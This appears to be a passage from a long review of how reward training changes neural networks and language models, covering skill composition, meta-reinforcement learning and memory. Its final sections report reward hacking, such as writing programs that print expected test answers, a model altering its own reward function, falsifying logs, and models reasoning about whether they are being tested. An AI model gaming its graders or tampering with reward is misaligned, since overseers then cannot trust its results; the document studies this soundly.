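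Accuracy on combinations of three functions rose from about 5 per cent to 30, and on combinations of four from 1 per cent to 15. When the reward training used only single functions, accuracy on combinations of three or more stayed close to zero. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the text of its own correct answers to the same two-function problems. With this method, accuracy on combinations of three never rose above 2.6 per cent.

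A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts can already do the task occasionally, so the rise to 30 per cent could be sharpening. Yuan and colleagues have better evidence from harder combinations, where the starting model stayed near zero even with many attempts and reward training greatly improved pass@k. The trained model was also less likely to ignore part of a combination or misunderstand how the functions fitted together, and more than half of its remaining failures were mistakes about a single function. The practice also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic Countdown skills but had practised combinations only on strings reached 35 per cent on unseen three-level Countdown problems.

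Yuan and colleagues think the pass@k comparisons on ordinary tests are partly an illusion. If the base model can already solve most of a test with enough attempts, reward training on similar problems creates little pressure to learn anything else, and the average will mostly reflect a reordering of solutions the model could already produce. This is a reasonable objection to generalizing from those tests, but it doesn't show that training on them added abilities.

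A language model may also have to combine information from its weights with information from its context. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about made-up biographies that needed one fact from each source. For example, the context might name a magazine's new editor, and the weights might hold the name of the editor's business partner. Supervised training on such questions gave 90 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but only 18 per cent when a question used a relation, such as "advisor", that had not appeared in any training question. Reward training greatly improved models that had first learned to use each source separately, including on the unfamiliar relations, but barely improved those that had learned the combined task from examples.

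Both studies found that the model must have the component skills first. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a further requirement in *Select and Improve*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two methods for arithmetic with disguised symbols. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits problems that ask for a result. Backward reasoning undoes them, which suits problems that give the result and ask for the starting number. The examples had two to five operations, and the problems in the later reward training had six to nine. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on these longer problems.

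| Methods in the examples | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

At first, the model that had seen both methods chose between them at random. With reward, it learned to match the method to the problem, usually within about 40 training steps, and then more slowly improved its use of each. The models that had seen only one method never developed the other. The backward-only model's score rose from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on the problems that suited its method and stayed at about 12 per cent on the rest.

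This experiment also tested chains of separate problems, each using the previous answer. Reward training improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the examples included two-part chains. Without those examples it did not, even though the model could solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. GRPO has little to strengthen when almost every attempt fails, so the difference may arise because Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-part combinations, which their larger model could sometimes get right, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more.

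Several other studies also found that practice on separate skills is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on individual mathematical skills after reward training but usually failed problems that needed two of them together, and they showed almost no sign of adopting new strategies. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but the reverse did not reliably hold. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40 per cent on three-part problems after ordinary reward training and 69 per cent after training that included two-part problems.

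Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of solutions in Countdown. An expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, while a + (b × (c − d)) has most of its operations on the right. Models trained by reward could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and produce structures that were new to them, but they remained unreliable on right-heavy structures.

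Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what language models can solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in their own runs of 500 to 1,000 steps, but they accept that new strategies appear to emerge from continued training on challenging problems. They regard how this happens as perhaps the most important open question.

In these results, reward training produces more than one kind of change. A model that learns to reason forward on one kind of problem and backward on another has changed when it does things it could already do, which is close to Skinner's picture. A model that practises combining two functions and then handles unfamiliar functions nested four deep has learned something more general than a preference among stored answers. It might represent how one function's output becomes the next one's input, but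 the accuracy scores can't show this, and nobody in these experiments edited such a representation to see whether the answers changed to match.

### How much a reward can convey

A different approach is to ask how much information the reward contains. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A reward that marks only success or failure conveys the most information, one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. When it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because a success conveys 6.6 bits but is rare, and each failure conveys only about 0.014 bits. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens and receive only one such reward, whereas supervised training provides a target for every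 token.

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at that AI company used this argument to predict that reward training would need only a small change to a network. They tested it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a matrix of weights W and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

new W = W + γ × B × A

where γ is a constant. At the lowest setting, rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the correction then has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. For the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 3 million. On two sets of mathematics problems, this tiny correction reached the same peak performance as reward training that could adjust all 8 billion weights.

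One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit or less per attempt, the rewards conveyed at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Thinking Machines makes the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained from its base model with reinforcement learning. Its training used about 5.3 million attempts, so the limit is about 5.3 million bits, or 660 kilobytes.

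The limit on how much information reward provides is a serious obstacle to teaching a large number of arbitrary facts through reward alone, but it doesn't distinguish sharpening existing skills from building new ones out of them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a common inference that reward can only bring out what the base model already contains, and asks how reward training can then work so well. Part of the answer is that useful changes may need few bits. Choosing the better of two methods for each of a thousand kinds of problem takes at most a thousand bits. Learning to work out the inner function first may not take many either, if the model already knows the functions.

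The calculation also covers only the reward. In the policy-gradient update, the reward only scales a change that depends on the text of the attempt, so two runs with the same sequence of rewards can leave different weights. Even a reward that is always 1, which conveys no information, would make whatever the model wrote more likely under Williams's rule without a baseline. GRPO would make no change, because every attempt's reward would equal the average.

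When a model solves a mathematics problem without tools, it writes the whole attempt itself, so it receives little from outside except the problem and the reward. An agent that uses tools can receive much more. Suppose a coding agent opens a file and finds a server's address, one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. It copies the address into its program, and the program passes its tests. If the agent succeeds half the time, the reward conveys at most one bit, but specifying the address takes ten. The update makes the agent more likely to write that address, and after enough similar episodes it might do so without opening the file. The ten bits came from the file, and the reward only determined whether training strengthened the attempt that contained them.

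So a reward is far too small to be a record of the attempt that earned it, but the update might still leave one.

### Whether a model can report what training changed

A model with a new tendency might be able to describe it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without including any description of the behaviour. When later asked about themselves, the models could often describe what they had learned to do. The training was supervised, so the models learned from answers the researchers supplied rather than from rewards.

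A model that describes its own tendencies might have inferred them from its training examples, as anyone else could, or it might have some access to them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these possibilities. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did. The data cannot explain this advantage, since the others had it too, so perhaps the network partly computes what it would do in the situation and then reports the result.

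Binder and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour after this training, and the predictions changed too. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept giving the old description. This is evidence that a model can have information about its current dispositions, although the models first needed training in making the predictions.

The same ability might survive reward training, since a model could work out what it would now do regardless of how it acquired that behavior. But Lampinen and colleagues found that networks often cannot use what they learned in one task in another, and solving problems is a very different task from describing oneself. To test this, researchers could use reward to give a model a new tendency, such as checking its arithmetic backwards, and then ask about it in a fresh conversation, where the model could not read its earlier attempts.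 They could train a second copy on the same problems with rewards assigned at random. If only the first copy reported the tendency, and did so before showing it in the conversation, the report would depend on what the rewards had changed.

Even an accurate report would not mean that the model remembered its training. A woman may know that she is afraid of dogs without remembering the dog that bit her. The bite helped cause what she says about herself, but she is describing how she is now. On Martin and Deutscher's causal theory of memory, she would remember the bite only if a state carried details of that event into her present account of it. The models in *Looking Inward* seem to be in a similar position, because when their behaviour changed, their predictions of it changed with it.

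A test of recollection would have to use details that did not affect the behaviour. Two copies of a model could train on the same ferry problem, except that the ferry leaves at 9:40 in one version and 10:15 in the other. The answer and the rewards would be the same. If each copy could later give its own departure time, something specific to the episode must have reached its weights. The address in the coding example shows how an update could put it there, even though the reward would contain no information about ferries.

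The copy might still be completing a familiar sentence, much as people can recite a poem without remembering how they learned it. To recollect the episode, it would also have to represent the ferry problem as something it had once worked on, and correctly distinguish problems it had encountered from similar ones it had not.

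## Learning while the weights stay fixed

A model that still has the ferry problem in its context can read the departure time there. Training with reward can teach a network to use such temporary information, held in its context or activations, well enough to keep learning new tasks after training ends. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described this approach, now called meta-reinforcement learning, in the same month.

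### A network that learns which arm pays

Wang and colleagues' simplest task was a two-armed bandit, which is like a pair of slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The network had 100 pulls on each pair, and the researchers reset its activations before each new pair. Before each pull, the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward as inputs. A standard reinforcement learning method used the same rewards to adjust the weights, aiming to increase the total over all 100 pulls.

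Training covered 20,000 pairs. A fixed preference for the left arm would have done no better than chance, because left was the better arm only half the time. As in the T-maze, the network could beat chance only if its choices depended on earlier events. Training therefore favoured weights that carried the results of earlier pulls forward in the activations and used them to choose the next arm. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new pairs, and it could still work out which arm was better.

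In one version of the task, one arm gave a reward on 75 per cent of pulls and the other on 25 per cent. An ideal player would start with even odds on which arm is better. A reward from arm A is three times as likely if A is the better arm, so it multiplies the odds that A is better by three. A pull of A without a reward divides those odds by three, and results from B have the opposite effect.

| Pull | Arm | Result | Probability that A is the better arm |
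|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | A | Reward | 0.75 |
| 2 | A | Nothing | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | Nothing | 0.25 |
| 4 | B | Reward | 0.10 |

After the third pull, the player switches to B without having tried it. After the fourth, another pull of B has a 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 chance of paying. The trained network may not do exactly this calculation, but to play well it needs something like the information in the last column in its activations.

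If someone resets the activations after the fourth pull, the network loses what it has learned about this pair, and its next pull has only a 50 per cent chance of reward. The weights are unchanged, so it can find the better arm again in a few pulls. If someone instead replaces the weights with those from before training, the activations still carry the results of the four pulls, but the network can no longer use them. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the slow adjustment of weights the outer loop of learning, and the fast learning in the activations the inner loop.

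When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network performed at chance, even though training still used reward to adjust the weights. When the network received the reward as an input and the two arms were unrelated, it did better than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results are averages for the best five of 100 training settings.

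Duan and colleagues compared their network with a close approximation to the Gittins index. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, the index 82.8 and random play 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the index 463.7. An identical network trained to imitate the index's choices performed as well as the index, so the original network had enough capacity, but training by reward had not produced weights that used it fully.

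### When a reward serves as information

The inner loop does not have to follow the law of effect, even when the outer loop does. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on games with 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms, a different one each game, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. Arm 11 paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm (0.2 meant arm 2). A player who ignores arm 11, tries the others in turn until one pays 5, and then keeps pulling that one earns an average of 11 per game. A player who pulls arm 11 first and then the arm it identifies earns an average of 0.55 on the first pull and 5 on each of the other four, for an average total of 20.55.

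The trained network pulled arm 11 once and then went straight to the best arm. Reward had made this strategy more likely over many games, as Thorndike would have expected. Within a game, however, the network responded to a poor reward of 0.2 from arm 11 by pulling arm 2, which it had not yet tried, because the 0.2 indicated that arm 2 was the best.

Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment by Harry Harlow. After enough practice with pairs of unfamiliar objects, Harlow's monkeys needed only one guess at a new pair to learn which object hid the food. The network did the same with photographs not used in training, choosing the rewarded one from the second trial onwards. Even with the best settings and the better of two architectures, only 43 per cent of training runs reached top performance.

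On the two-step task, the network's choices followed the planner's pattern, although it had been trained with a model-free method. Wang and colleagues accept that these choices might be fixed habits of the kind Akam and colleagues described, since each action led to the same states with the same probabilities in every episode.

### Replacing outdated information

In the bandit example, the network had to abandon its early preference for A. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues tested how well agents replace outdated information. They joined several T-mazes in a row and showed a new cue at the start of each corridor. The agent had to take every turn correctly, so remembering a cue from an earlier corridor could only mislead it.

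The researchers trained five kinds of agent ten times each. The first used an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Wang and colleagues had used. The second used a memory whose traces fade at set rates, the third a matrix that it learned to adjust, and the fourth a transformer. The fifth had no memory. The table gives the success rates when corridor lengths varied randomly between 1 and 10 steps.

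| Corridors | LSTM | Fading traces | Matrix | Transformer | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The fading memory could keep one cue perfectly but failed when a series of cues came at unpredictable intervals. When all the corridors had the same length, it succeeded every time in seven of eight settings, one more than the LSTM. The transformer completed one corridor about half the time and three corridors about an eighth of the time, close to what an agent would achieve by guessing every turn. It apparently never learned to use even a single cue, so its other scores are weak evidence about overwriting. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the transformer trains poorly when rewards are rare.

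They attribute the LSTM's success to its gates, which control how much of the old information it keeps and how much new information it adds:

new stored value = f × old stored value + i × new input

Suppose the agent stores +1 for left and −1 for right. In the middle of a corridor, gate f should be 1 and gate i should be 0, so that the stored value stays the same. When a right cue follows a left one, keeping the old value and adding the new one gives 1 − 1 = 0, which loses both cues. Setting f to 0 and i to 1 instead replaces the old value with −1, the correct value for right. Reward can train the network to set the gates this way. A recurrent network without gates succeeded in far fewer settings, which supports this explanation.

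In a harder test, agents had to find coloured cubes on a grid while other cubes moved, so they had to update some remembered locations and keep others. Every agent scored zero. But the LSTM scored only 0.52 even with a single cube and no locations to overwrite, so selective updating may not have been the only obstacle.

### Rewards in a language model's context

A language model can also receive its earlier attempts and rewards as text. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that language models can learn from such rewards without any special training. They tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 scored each step from 0 to 3, and the researchers added the attempt and its scores to the context. Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90 per cent of the problems, compared with 49 per cent when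 it made separate attempts without this history.

The model performed worse when Song and colleagues set all the rewards to zero. This suggests that it was using the rewards, but the zeros also marked every attempt as a failure. In addition, some prompts asked the model to build on the attempts with the highest rewards, which it couldn't pick out when all the rewards were equal. False rewards that still vary are a better test of whether the model uses the rewards.

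Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran that test with programming problems and a simulated science laboratory. Qwen-3.5-9B did better with its earlier attempts in context than without them. It improved about as much with random rewards or no rewards as with the real ones, and nearly as much when the researchers reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts appeared best.

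They then gave six models the same earlier attempts with true, random or reversed rewards. True rewards led to better results than random rewards, reversed rewards and no history in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. This count may be too low, because a model that solved a problem every time with both true and false rewards would count as insensitive to reward.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated particular programs from its context. It repeated the best program in 3.0 per cent of its answers when the reward was true and 1.6 per cent when the label made that program look like the worst. The rewards therefore changed the model's behaviour in the right direction. But moving the best program to the end of the context had a larger effect, raising the figure from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. Explicitly instructing the model not to repeat earlier attempts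 barely changed how often it repeated them overall.

These findings weaken the claim that language models generally carry out reinforcement learning in context, but they don't rule it out for GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models, and a score for each step is more informative than one score for a whole program. The contrast with the bandit network is also understandable. Only the reward indicates which arm of a bandit is better, and training rewarded the network for using that information. A language model can get useful ideas from an earlier program whatever score that program received, and ordinary training may never have required the model to learn from scores.

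### Training a model to learn from its attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model in much the same way as the bandit network. Qwen3-4B had up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection stayed in its context. Training also gave earlier attempts credit for later success, multiplied by 0.6 for each step back. If the third attempt earned a reward of 1, the first received 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Training could then make a failed attempt more likely if it had revealed something useful.

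The table gives the percentage of Minesweeper games that the model had solved after one, two and three attempts, with its weights fixed.

| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with written reflections | 5.5 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Best ordinary reward training | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Trained across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |

Reflections hardly helped the untrained model. Without them, its score rose from 4.5 to 8.6. The model trained across attempts did worse than the ordinary one at first, but gained 30 points from two more tries. It may have given up some early wins to explore, as the bandit network did with arm 11. Training across attempts also gave the highest final scores in Sokoban and a simulated shopping task.

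Jiang and colleagues found the reflections more useful than the full record of earlier moves. The final Minesweeper score was 80.5 per cent with only the reflections in context and 69.5 per cent with only the moves. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to train language agents to adapt to opponents.

### Notes that go out of date

Many assistants keep notes outside the context and retrieve some of them when a new request arrives. The notes can last for months, and anyone can read or edit them. Lampinen and colleagues supplied their networks with relevant episodes, but an assistant has to find the right note itself and recognise when it is no longer true.

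Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 invented users. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers hid such statements in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question. They asked directly whether the user still cycled to work. They also requested a maintenance plan for the bike, which assumed that the user did, and practical help, such as a commuting plan for the week.

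The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly when given the whole history. When an old fact had changed indirectly, as in the cycling example, it was right on 69 per cent of the direct questions and 55 per cent of the practical ones, but on only 14 per cent of those that assumed the old fact. The model could often work out that something had changed when asked directly, but it usually answered as if the old fact were still true when the user assumed it was.

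Systems that stored notes had similar trouble. The best of those already available was LightMem, which scored 17.8 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as its language model. On the direct questions and those that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new information 77.5 per cent of the time. Even when it retrieved that information, it failed 56 per cent of the direct questions and 99 per cent of those that assumed the old fact. Part of the problem arose when the new information first came in. LightMem found the corresponding old note in about 60 per cent of cases, but marked only 3.3 per cent of those notes for revision.

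Chao and colleagues then built a system that checks which notes a new statement makes doubtful, including notes on related subjects, and revises or blocks them before anyone asks a question. With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent when the model received the history directly. But the researchers designed both the system and the test, and the system still answered fewer than half of the practical questions correctly.

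Revising notes more often can make a system perform worse. *AtomMem* (2026) compares a system that rewrites a stored fact only when new information contradicts it with one that rewrites facts about the same thing more freely. The second system did worse on every measure, apparently because repeated rewriting gradually distorted the facts. If the assistant relies on an outdated or distorted note, that note meets the earlier criteria for a representation, because it stands for something about the user and is wrong.

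### Learning without recollection in people

Damage to different parts of the human brain can affect gradual learning and recollection separately. The neuroscientists Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire published the best-known evidence in 1996, using a task in which people learn to predict the weather from cards. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the usual design. Each trial shows one, two or three of four cards, which makes 14 possible patterns, and the person guesses rain or sun and then learns the answer. One card goes with rain and another with sun, each 75 per cent of the time. The other two are weaker clues, correct 57 per cent of the time. No single trial reveals these odds, so people improve gradually.

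Knowlton and her colleagues found that patients with amnesia learned to predict the weather at a normal rate but had very poor memory of the training session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects a brain region called the striatum, remembered the session but failed to learn the task. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The results from the patients with Parkinson's disease rule out the explanation that predicting the weather is simply easier than remembering the session, because these patients could do the supposedly harder thing but not the easier one.

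The separation is less clear than this summary suggests. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* notes that the patients with amnesia performed normally for at least the first 50 trials, which leaves open whether recollection helps with longer practice. Healthy people may use both kinds of learning. In *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2016) shortened the training time from seven seconds to three. People who learned by guessing could then explain less of what they had learned but predicted just as accurately, while people who had studied the cards and outcomes together became less accurate.

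Studies of other patients complicate this account. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region often involved in amnesia, struggled to learn the outcomes of overlapping patterns. Some knew the outcome of each pattern but did little better than chance when they had to estimate the odds more abstractly. In *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes*, Parkinson's disease slowed both the early, deliberate phase of learning and the later phase when responses become habitual, but only the later problem grew with the severity of the disease.

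Even so, the 1996 result is hard to reconcile with the view that all learning is one kind of change. Skinner's description fits the patients with amnesia fairly well, because training changed how they responded to the cards but left them little memory of the session. They might still have had internal estimates of the odds without being able to report them. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered something from the session, but it did not make them better at the task.

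The bandit network would reproduce only half of this pattern. Resetting its activations removes what it has learned about the current arms but leaves its skill intact, much as amnesia spares learning in the weather task. But restoring its untrained weights would remove the skill and also make the information in its activations useless. The network can store which arm gave a reward only because reinforcement has shaped its weights to record such results and act on them. It now pulls B because of what it has stored about the present pair of arms.

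## Whether a trained agent pursues reward or repeats what was rewarded

The bandit network looks like it is pursuing reward when it switches to arm B. MENACE also plays winning moves more and more often, but few people would say that it wants to win. A language model that does what its training rewarded could resemble either one. The difference matters for predicting its behavior, because we can predict a reinforced disposition from the training history, whereas an agent with a goal acts on what it currently believes.

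Suppose training rewarded a coding model for putting comments in its programs, and users wanted comments too. The model now writes them, perhaps out of habit, to please users, or to satisfy the grader that scores its output. The programs would look the same in all three cases unless the model learned, without any further reward, that users or the grader now preferred programs without comments.

| Why the model writes comments | After it learns that users no longer want them | After it learns that the grader no longer rewards them |
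|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps writing them | Keeps writing them |
| To please users | Stops | Keeps writing them |
| To satisfy the grader | Keeps writing them | Stops |

This is outcome devaluation with a changed belief in place of a spoiled flavour.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward in the game and ends the level.

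The game became a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers would have counted dying on the way or getting stuck as a failure of ability instead.

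In training, the coin had always been at the end of the level, so reward could not favour getting the coin over running to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment with the same result, but found that slightly varying the coin's position in training changed the agent's behaviour. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent collected coins placed anywhere in new levels.

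An agent that runs right will pick up some coins anyway, so the number it collects can be a misleading measure of whether it pursues them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, which kept learning in the test levels without any reward, went back for the coin in a situation where the first agent stayed stuck.

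The first agent's behaviour could come from a desire to reach the end of the level or from a simple tendency to run right. It could even come from the pursuit of reward, since an agent that wanted reward and believed that it came from touching the last wall would also run past the coin. To test this, one would have to change that belief and see whether the agent took a different route, which is hard with an agent that knows only what is on its screen.

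### Turner's argument and the replies

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that we should not expect agents trained by reward to make reward their goal. In policy-gradient training, reward sets the size and direction of a change to the network. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button after each success. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot later learns that the button causes these changes. Turner doubts that it would then try to seize the button, because it made none of its earlier decisions for the sake of the button, so training has not strengthened a tendency to pursue it.

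He allows that the result could differ if the learner were already thinking about reward. Someone who picks a pizza because they like pizza may come to choose pizza more often, but if they pick it while thinking about how rewarding it will be, they may also become more inclined to choose things for the sake of reward.

Turner also argues that Watkins and Dayan's proof about Q-learning does not show that enough training always produces an agent that maximises reward, because the proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A person who learned that way would eventually discover how rewarding cocaine is and cross the world to get it. People do not try everything, and a capable agent would not either, since some actions would destroy it.

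This argument accepts the law of effect but not Skinner's conclusion, because reward can strengthen thoughts and plans. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Critics replied that training will favour an agent that aims at reward whenever doing the task correctly doesn't earn the most reward. Suppose that on 5 of every 100 problems, a grader rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. A model that tries to answer correctly can earn at most 95 rewards, while a model that works out what the grader will accept can earn 100. If a model sometimes reasons in the second way, training will strengthen that reasoning. With a perfect grader, both models could earn 100, and reward would give neither an advantage. Turner's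 argument is therefore strongest when graders make no mistakes, which his critics pointed out is a very demanding condition.

Others named systems that do optimise reward. Some programs draw several answers from a language model, score each with a learned model of reward, and return the one with the highest score. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches ahead for moves that lead to a win. But the designers built in the search in both cases, so these systems are not evidence of what policy-gradient training produces by itself.

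Networks like the one in the bandit experiments are a better counterexample. A network with no inputs that has learned to pull the left arm will keep pulling it after the arms change places, whereas one that receives its own rewards as input can learn to switch. A policy-gradient method can thus produce an agent that uses information about reward to get more of it. In a bandit, however, earning reward is the whole task. The network never has to choose between earning reward and doing the task, so its success does not make it a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

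Theories of motivation treat reward both as a simple innate signal that drives learning and as the thing a person or animal is trying to get. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that these are different things. When a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, the reward signal raises the value the mouse assigns to the sound. On his account, the signal is evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to obtain, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about distance. An agent that stimulated its own reward signal would be giving itself misleading evidence, like someone who deliberately looks at an optical illusion.

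The proposal explains how reward signals could shape a learner without the learner wanting them. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of basic value accurate. So it is unclear whether such an estimate can be wrong in the way the ant's estimate of its position can.

### What Turner changed his mind about

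Language models often exploit flaws in their graders, for example by writing a program that prints the expected test answers without computing them. People call this reward hacking, and some took it as evidence against Turner. In a later essay he replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may find an unintended way to get a high score on its task, or it may try to increase the reward signal for its own sake. His argument had concerned only the second, and he thinks almost all observed cases are of the first. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

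Turner retracts one argument. In 2022 he argued that an agent would have to start pursuing reward early in training, before it knew that reward existed. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has read about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before its reward training begins. It can therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts if they lead to success. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the reward-seeking machines they have read about.

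He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. Given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, a model would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in a wide range of situations. The tendency would have to come from standard reward training, without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it, and not just exploit a badly written test.

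Turner warns against relying on what a model writes while it reasons. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may mean only that it wants to do well, may be repeating a stereotype from its training text, or may want reward as a means to something else.

### How often models reason about their graders

This kind of reasoning has nevertheless become common enough to measure. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model that reasons about how a test will score its answer is metagaming, even if it is wrong about the scoring or its answer doesn't change.

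They studied a part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that used reward to improve its capabilities and came before safety training. During this stage, the model increasingly wrote in alignment tests that it might be in such a test, with the share of responses saying so rising from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the stage included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, since metagaming also rose steadily on a test where responses stayed about the same length.

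The table shows the percentage of responses that contained metagaming at the end of this stage and in the version of o3 that OpenAI deployed after further training.

| Test | End of capabilities training | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that cannot be completed | 62.1 | 58.3 |
| A quiz in which a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5 | 54.5 |
| A record-keeping task that tempts the model to falsify a log | 54.9 | 2.7 |

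Misaligned actions also fell on the last of these tests, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Metagaming was rare in everyday use. They confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent.

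A model can think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards, or act on a belief about the grader that it never wrote down. So these rates don't measure how many of its actions depend on such beliefs.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A more direct test is to change the belief and see what happens to the behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, did this with language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (a training process, test or monitor) and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a game-playing agent that circles endlessly to collect points is not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a grader. Unlike Turner's test, the definition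 does not require a model to tamper with its reward.

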